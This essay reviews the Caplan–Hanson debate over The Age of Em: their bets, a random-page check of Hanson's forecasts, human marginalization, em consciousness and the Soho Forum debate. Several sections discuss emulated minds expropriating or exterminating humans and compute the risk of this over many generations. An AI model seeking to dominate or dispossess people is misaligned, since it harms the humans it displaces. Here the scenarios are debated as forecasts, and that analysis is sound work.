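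He still argued that bottlenecks, especially political ones, would limit growth. He asked how world output could more than double in a year when a building permit can take a decade, although a rise of 30 per cent would be enough for Barnett to win. The exam bet shows that forecasts from a general base rate can be badly wrong about a particular technology, but raising world output by 30 per cent is much harder than passing exams.

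*My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes Caplan's bet of $5,000 against $1,000 from Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky wins if world output reaches four times its 2024 level, or falls to half of it, in any year up to 2044. Quadrupling in 20 years takes growth of about 7 per cent a year. Caplan can expect to profit from these bets if he thinks his chance of losing is below about one in five or one in six, so they don't show that he would accept odds of a million to one.

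### Ranking Hanson against other professors

Hanson knew that anyone could find a few mistakes among his hundreds of forecasts, so he asked Caplan to imagine a large random sample of tenured social scientists who, like him, used standard theories to forecast the em era. Hanson asked what percentile he would reach in that group for accuracy and for number of forecasts.

On Econlib in 2016, Caplan put Hanson at the 20th percentile for the accuracy of his claims and the 99th or even 99.9th for their number. Caplan thought everything depended on which people employers copied, and no standard theory covers that. He argued that if employers copied docile people and enslaved the copies, at least 90 per cent of the book's details would be wrong. He wished Hanson had defended the book's foundations as carefully as he had defended those of his article on futarchy, a proposal to use betting markets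 to choose government policies.

Hanson replied that most of the details had little to do with docility. For example, easy copying would lower wages and raise growth, and firms could train a few ems and then copy them. Traffic congestion would still affect the size of cities, and how much ems noticed delays in virtual reality would depend on how fast they ran. He is right about these examples, which follow from copying and speed rather than temperament. But nobody can check Caplan's percentiles, because the other professors never made any forecasts.

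### Five random pages

Checking random pages was more promising. Caplan used a random number generator to choose five pages from the sections on economics, organization and sociology, three of the book's six. In *Hanson's Predictions*, on Bet On It, he commented on 23 passages and concluded that he was now inclined to call Hanson "only 80% wrong". He admitted he didn't know how to score the exercise.

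Hanson set aside four of the passages. Caplan had said he couldn't judge one and had disputed the word "participate" in another, and Hanson thought Caplan had misread the other two. Of the remaining 19, Hanson counted seven where Caplan agreed with him and 12 where Caplan disagreed, which would make Hanson 63 per cent wrong. He attributed six of the disagreements to docility and said that without them he would be only 31 per cent wrong. To get that figure, all six have to be counted as correct. If they are left out instead, Caplan disagreed with six of 13 passages, or 46 per cent.

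| Method of counting | Wrong | Judged | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every passage Caplan could judge | 15 | 22 | 68% |
| Also count "Very vague, but ok" as wrong | 18 | 22 | 82% |
| Set aside Hanson's four passages | 12 | 19 | 63% |
| Set aside the four and count six docility disagreements as right | 6 | 19 | 32% |
| Set aside the four and leave out the six docility disagreements | 6 | 13 | 46% |

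Counting Caplan's three verdicts of "Very vague, but ok" as failures gives a figure close to his 80 per cent. That would be harsh, since a vague forecast can still be right.

Hanson's count of six is probably too low. Caplan also appealed to "robot-like" ems when he rejected a forecast of reduced product variety, and to slavery when he denied that the human share of wealth would shrink. So eight of the 12 disagreements depend on his view of ems as docile slaves. This supports Caplan's claim that the premise is crucial, at least on these pages. It also means he found only four other things to dispute in the 19 passages.

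Two of those four concern cities. Caplan doubted that ems would gather in huge cities, because telecommuting has had little effect on where people live and virtual beings have few social reasons to live close together. Hanson answered that fast ems would notice how long signals take to cross a city. To an em running a thousand times faster than a human, a signal sent 100 kilometres and back would seem to take at least two-thirds of a second. This delay is a good reason for fast ems to live near the ems they work with. But one of Hanson's readers pointed to an Amazon review in which an economist complained that the book doesn't show what ems would gain from large cities.

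Caplan also asked why computer viruses would not trouble ems the way germs trouble humans, and Hanson pointed to operating systems that engineers can prove are secure. In their last dispute, over innovation, Hanson expected most of it to come from many small improvements, as in the past. Caplan thought this pattern might reverse because ems would be copies of so few people, and Hanson replied that he had no idea what Caplan had in mind.

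Five pages are a small sample. Even if the 19 judgements were independent, they would be compatible with a true error rate of about 40 to 80 per cent. They are not independent, because all six docility disagreements Hanson counted come from two pages about clans, the groups formed by copies of one person. Choosing other pages in place of those two could have changed the result a lot. Caplan also left out the section on physics, where docility should matter least.

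The test measured how far Caplan agreed with Hanson, not how accurate Hanson's predictions were. Hanson had asked for a comparison with accepted academic theories, and he complained that Caplan had cited no sources. A simple count of agreements can also hide disagreement. In the first passage, Hanson predicts that an em economy would grow "much faster" than today's. Caplan called this reasonable because he took it to mean a few extra percentage points a year, so it counts as an agreement even though growth was one of the subjects on which they disagreed most.

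## What would happen to biological humans, and do ems matter morally?

Early in the book, Hanson sets aside the usual questions about ems, such as whether they are conscious and whether a copy of you would be you. Caplan's first criticism was that Hanson only pretends to do this. Caplan thought Hanson assumed throughout the book that "ems are just as human as you or me", and cited as evidence how little the book said about biological humans. He pointed to a passage in which Hanson advises readers to quit if they see no point in imagining the lives of their descendants. Hanson meant ems, but to Caplan the word "descendants" means biological humans.

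Caplan argued that an agnostic author would have split the book evenly between ems and humans. In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, he put the humans' actual share at about 2 per cent.

Hanson called Caplan's complaint about the book's treatment of humans and ems a matter of language and emphasis. He thought a book that kept replacing "people" with "machines that act like humans" would be unreadable. He also said that very little happens to biological humans during the em era, so giving ems no more space than humans would have made the book very short. Caplan found this bizarre, because in Hanson's scenario humans become fabulously rich and stop working almost overnight. He wanted to know how happy they would be, how many children they would have, and what would happen to status, politics and religion. He suspected that Hanson would lose interest in humans once trillions of ems existed. Hanson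 attributed the complaint to Caplan's belief that robots can't be conscious.

This criticism doesn't affect most of Hanson's forecasts. An em lawyer pushes down legal fees whether or not she feels anything, and a year or two is too short for birth rates or religions to change much. But Hanson also judges the em world, and that judgment depends on ems being conscious. He writes that to most ems "it seems good to be an em". In his chapter summaries, he counts it in the em world's favour that so many creatures would find their lives worth living, which they could not do without having experiences.

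### Rich but marginal

Hanson writes that the em era marginalizes humans, as industry marginalized foragers and subsistence farmers, and that he is breaking a taboo by predicting that robots will dominate the world. Caplan's third and fifth criticisms were that "marginalize" and "dominate" are strange words to use when humans own almost everything. He argued that nobody would call foragers marginalized if they owned 90 per cent of the industrial world's assets. He also argued that ordinary workers don't dominate shareholders, and he saw no reason to pity General Motors' majority shareholders for not assembling cars themselves.

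Hanson replied that he had borrowed his audiences' language. People at his talks complained that humans would no longer be at the centre of the action, even when they understood that humans could own most of the em world "for a while".

Hanson expects humans' total wealth to grow quickly but become a small fraction of all wealth, because humans would choose worse investments than ems and spend more of their income. On Bet On It, where he checked the book's pages, Caplan answered that ems would own nothing, so humans would keep everything no matter how badly they managed it. He also compared humans to chief executives, who control their firms without following every detail.

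Both of Caplan's comparisons are doubtful because ems would be too fast for human owners to supervise. An owner might keep collecting dividends but could hardly direct the firm. "Marginalized" fairly describes how much influence such owners would have, but it is misleading about how well they would live.

### A small risk repeated many times

Hanson expects ems to leave humans alone for reasons similar to those that protect retirees today. People don't kill retirees and take their property, partly because this would threaten the laws and markets that everyone relies on, and partly because they have close ties to retirees. Ems would also retire, to a slower speed, and would then be vulnerable in similar ways. So they may be reluctant to rob humans if both groups depend on the same institutions and many ems still have ties to humans.

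Caplan's tenth criticism was that ems would experience millennia in one human year, so even an unlikely event would have many chances to happen. He concluded that if each generation of ems had a 0.5 per cent chance of expropriating humanity, the chance per calendar year would be around 40 per cent.

The chance that humans keep their property is 0.995 after one generation and 0.995ⁿ after *n* generations, so the chance that they have lost it is 1 − 0.995ⁿ. This comes to 39.4 per cent after 100 generations, so Caplan needs about 100 generations in a calendar year.

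A hundred generations a year is too many at the typical speed given in the book. Most ems in Hanson's scenario run at about a thousand times human speed, so they experience about a thousand years per calendar year, and 100 generations would last only ten years each. Generations of 25 years, about the human length, would reduce the number to 40 and the risk to 18 per cent. In an interview with Klein (2016), *Q&A With Robin Hanson*, Hanson said an em's useful career might last a century of its own time. If a generation lasted that long, there would be only ten in a year and the risk would be 5 per cent.

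In *Variations*, one of the book's later chapters, Hanson estimates that the typical speed is within a factor of four of a thousand. The result depends heavily on where in that range it falls:

| Typical em speed (multiple of human speed) | Risk per calendar year, 25-year generations | Risk per calendar year, 100-year generations |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 5% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 18% | 5% |
| 4,000 | 55% | 18% |

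If the em era lasts two years, the risks in the middle row rise to 33 and 10 per cent. Caplan's 40 per cent is possible on Hanson's assumptions, but near the top of the range. Hanson gave some reason for such a high estimate by writing that the era's year or two might feel like several millennia to typical ems. At a thousand times human speed, it would feel like one or two millennia.

The formula also assumes that the risk in each generation is independent of the risk in the others. But most ems would be copies of the same thousand or so people, and many would work for a century, so one generation's attitude to humans would be a good guide to the next one's. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that ems are hostile, in which case the risk is 10 per cent per generation, and that otherwise there is no risk. The risk in the first generation is then 0.5 per cent, just as Caplan assumed. But the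 total risk over 100 generations is only 5 per cent, because there is a 95 per cent chance that ems aren't hostile in any generation.

But the risk might grow. Caplan expected ems to develop their own identity and social circles within a few generations, while humans lived off their investments and contributed nothing. If the risk started at 0.5 per cent per generation and rose by half a percentage point with each generation of 100 subjective years, the cumulative risk would reach 24 per cent after ten generations, or one calendar year, about five times the figure for a constant risk.

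Caplan gave no evidence for the 0.5 per cent, so the 40 per cent is not an estimate of the actual risk. His argument is still a good reason to distrust reassurance based on how safe humans would be in a single em generation. In his rejoinder he also went from humans losing their property to humans being "likely to be wiped out". Losing property would be more deadly in the em era than it usually is, since people who can't earn wages would starve without property or charity.

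Hanson did not dispute the arithmetic. He said Caplan had misread him as offering more reassurance than he could, because "a reasonable hope" is different from "don't worry". He also said he could say little about what would happen after the em era. He had already written in the book that a collapse or big revolution could kill both humans and retired ems. His policy advice includes mixing human and em institutions, which the comparison with pensioners requires.

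### Docile or dangerous

Caplan explained why humans live splendidly in his fifth criticism but are robbed or killed by ems in his tenth. The fifth was about the em era as Hanson describes it, and the tenth was about what would follow from Hanson's assumptions. Caplan thought ems with human-like minds would probably do terrible things to the first humans who met them, while docile ems would leave humans in charge of politics and business. He expected ems to be docile, so he hoped the em era would come.

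This makes human safety depend on the earlier dispute about whom employers would copy. An employer who insists on docility gives up much talent, so competition would push employers toward the ems Caplan considers dangerous. Docile ems would not be entirely safe either, because they would obey owners who wanted to use them against other humans. But Caplan is too quick to assume that human-like ems would turn on humans. Most people with power over pensioners leave them alone, and he needs a reason to expect ems to behave worse.

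### What would human extinction cost?

On 13 June Caplan (2016) asked Hanson to rate three situations from 0 (hell) to 10 (paradise): the Earth as it is now, the em era as Hanson describes it, and the em era if humans go extinct within a calendar year. Hanson repeated that he was writing as an expert on facts, not values. He took the questions to be about the value of the whole future, and interpreted the first as humans continuing without any AI until they died out naturally. He rated that 2. He rated reaching the em era, with a decent chance of continuing further, 5, or 4.9 if biological humans died out a year later.

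Caplan (2016) wrote that he had expected and feared this answer. He was sure that Hanson would be horrified to see robots kill everyone he knew, and could not understand why Hanson felt no need to reconcile that horror with his optimism about the distant future. To Caplan, human extinction would be the worst thing that ever happened, and even an infinite number of ems would not mitigate it.

Hanson protested in the comments that a fall from 5.0 to 4.9 was "a HUGE harm", because the total value of the future is huge. This answers the charge of indifference, but Caplan could have made a better objection. On Hanson's scale, reaching the em era adds 3 points and human extinction subtracts 0.1, so Hanson would have to prefer an em era that was certain to kill all humans within a year to a future without AI.

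Such a small loss is less strange if ems matter as much as humans do. With a trillion ems, the more than 7 billion humans alive in 2016 would make up less than 1 per cent of the population. Judging the loss therefore depends on whether ems matter morally, a question Hanson had tried to set aside.

### Would ems feel anything?

Caplan set out his doubts about conscious machines most fully in an August essay on Econlib (2016). He argued that we can observe only our own thoughts and feelings, so we have to infer that other people have them. This inference is difficult because many things express feelings without having any. A diary contains first-person statements about thoughts, and *War and Peace* expresses more complex thoughts than most people do, but nobody thinks a book is conscious. Responding to what we do is not enough either, since turning up the difficulty of a chess program doesn't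 make anyone wonder whether it has started to feel. And a monk who takes a vow of silence still has thoughts, even though he no longer expresses them.

Caplan concluded that a machine that acts as if it has feelings may not have any. To those who say that whatever quacks like a duck is a duck, he replied that the world is already full of duck calls. He promised his own solution, which he said strongly suggested that AIs are no more conscious than Choose Your Own Adventure novels.

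Caplan's readers objected that books do not closely imitate conscious beings. This is a strong reply in the case of ems. A diary contains claims about feelings because a conscious person wrote them, but an em would produce such claims through a model of the same process that leads a human to make them, which is much better evidence of consciousness. One reader, Tom Davies, asked Caplan to imagine replacing a brain with an emulation one neuron at a time, and to say when consciousness would stop. Another, Matt Skene, answered with a thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block, in which the population of China copies a brain's activity by passing signals to one another. It seems odd to think that this would create an extra mind, even if the copy were perfect.

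The two men had disagreed about uploads before the book came out. In *Philosophy Kills*, Hanson quotes Caplan as saying that an upload "is merely a simulation" and "wouldn't be you". Hanson, who has arranged for his head to be frozen when he dies, hoping to be uploaded, calls defective philosophies of mind a leading cause of death. In *A Philosophical Bet*, Caplan argues that if brain science shows anything, it shows that feelings require a biological brain. He says a computer simulation of a brain would not be conscious, just as it could not put out a fire, though a real brain could if you poured it on the flames.

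That analogy works only if consciousness is like wetness, which a simulated storm doesn't produce. A simulated calculator does add, because adding means getting from the inputs to the right outputs by suitable steps. Caplan and Hanson disagree about whether consciousness is more like wetness or adding.

Hanson thinks Caplan trusts his intuitions too much, as he explains in *Beware Concept Intuitions*. Caplan finds it obvious that nothing can be both mind and matter, and concludes that conscious machines are impossible. Hanson replies that evolution gave us these categories because they were useful to our ancestors, and that people once drew equally confident conclusions from the difference between living and dead things. In June he had made the point more rudely, accusing Caplan of caring only about creatures made of atoms with eight protons (oxygen). This is a caricature, since Caplan's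 claim is about living brains, but Caplan still needs to explain what living tissue adds.

Hanson's argument shows only that conscious ems are possible, but Caplan needs to be much more certain that ems aren't conscious. In July Caplan called his own scenario, in which owners threaten most ems with horrible pain, a "great outcome" for anyone who thinks ems aren't conscious, because they would feel no more than paper in a shredder. If ems are conscious, the scenario is slavery on a scale far beyond anything in history. Even someone who gave ems only a 10 per cent chance of being conscious would have to give a trillion of them as much weight as 100 billion people.

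### The Soho Forum debate

The Soho Forum's (2016) resolution for the October debate was "Robots will eventually dominate the world and eliminate human abilities to earn wages." Hanson argued for it and Caplan against.

Much of the evening was about whom employers would copy. According to Skenazy (2016), in *What Will Happen When the Robots Take Over?*, Hanson expected them to choose the most brilliant workers, which she took to mean cutthroats. Caplan asked why anyone would copy people who wanted to kill them, when humans had already bred lovable dogs from wolves. Another version of Skenazy's report, *What happens when the robots take over?*, quotes him as saying that employers would have 7 billion people to choose from, while a normal employer has five. He also doubted that many people would agree to be sliced up for a simulation. Hanson thought they might after seeing many others do it.

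One of the speakers (Skenazy's two versions differ on which) suggested that the first five generations of robots might keep humans around out of leftover warmth or gratitude. At a thousand times human speed, five century-long generations would pass in six months.

They also argued about the word "dominate". Caplan complained afterward that Hanson had retreated to a weak sense, roughly "to be the most important part of". Hanson said that tractors already dominate agriculture, and denied that Mark Zuckerberg dominates Facebook. Caplan found this odd because the robots in Hanson's book dominate in every sense. As proof, he reported that Hanson had eventually admitted to a 30 per cent chance of ems exterminating mankind within a year of their creation. Hanson commented that he had meant to say "at most" 30 per cent and wasn't sure what he had said. Either way, the risk is large, whereas Hanson's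 summary describes humans as "mostly enjoying a comfortable retirement".

Caplan also had to argue that robots would not end human wages, although in June he had written "Agree" beside Hanson's forecast that few humans could earn wages in competition with ems. The positions are compatible because the forecast assumed that ems exist, which Caplan thought almost impossible, while the resolution covered all robots. Caplan (2016) later posted the video, and a reader, Mark Bahner, noted that about 18 minutes in, Hanson asked what computers would never be able to do. Caplan answered that they would never come up with an original argument or original music. AI programs now write new songs and prove new theorems, which weakens his examples.

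The audience voted before and after the debate. As many people switched from Caplan's side to Hanson's as went the other way.

### Later views on survival

Hanson has remained less alarmed about AI than you might expect from his 30 per cent figure. In an interview with AI Impacts, a project that researches the future of AI, he said AI would be a big part of the world when it arrived and would deserve a fair amount of effort at some point, but he thought it was probably too early.

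In June 2016 Caplan wrote that he was "not even slightly worried" about robots wiping out mankind, and the following January he bet on it. He paid Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan paid first because Yudkowsky could not have collected after the world ended. Doubling the money over 13 years is a return of about 5.5 per cent a year above inflation. If Caplan could have earned 3 per cent elsewhere, the bet would be worth making even at a one-in-four chance of doom, so we can infer little from it about how confident he is.
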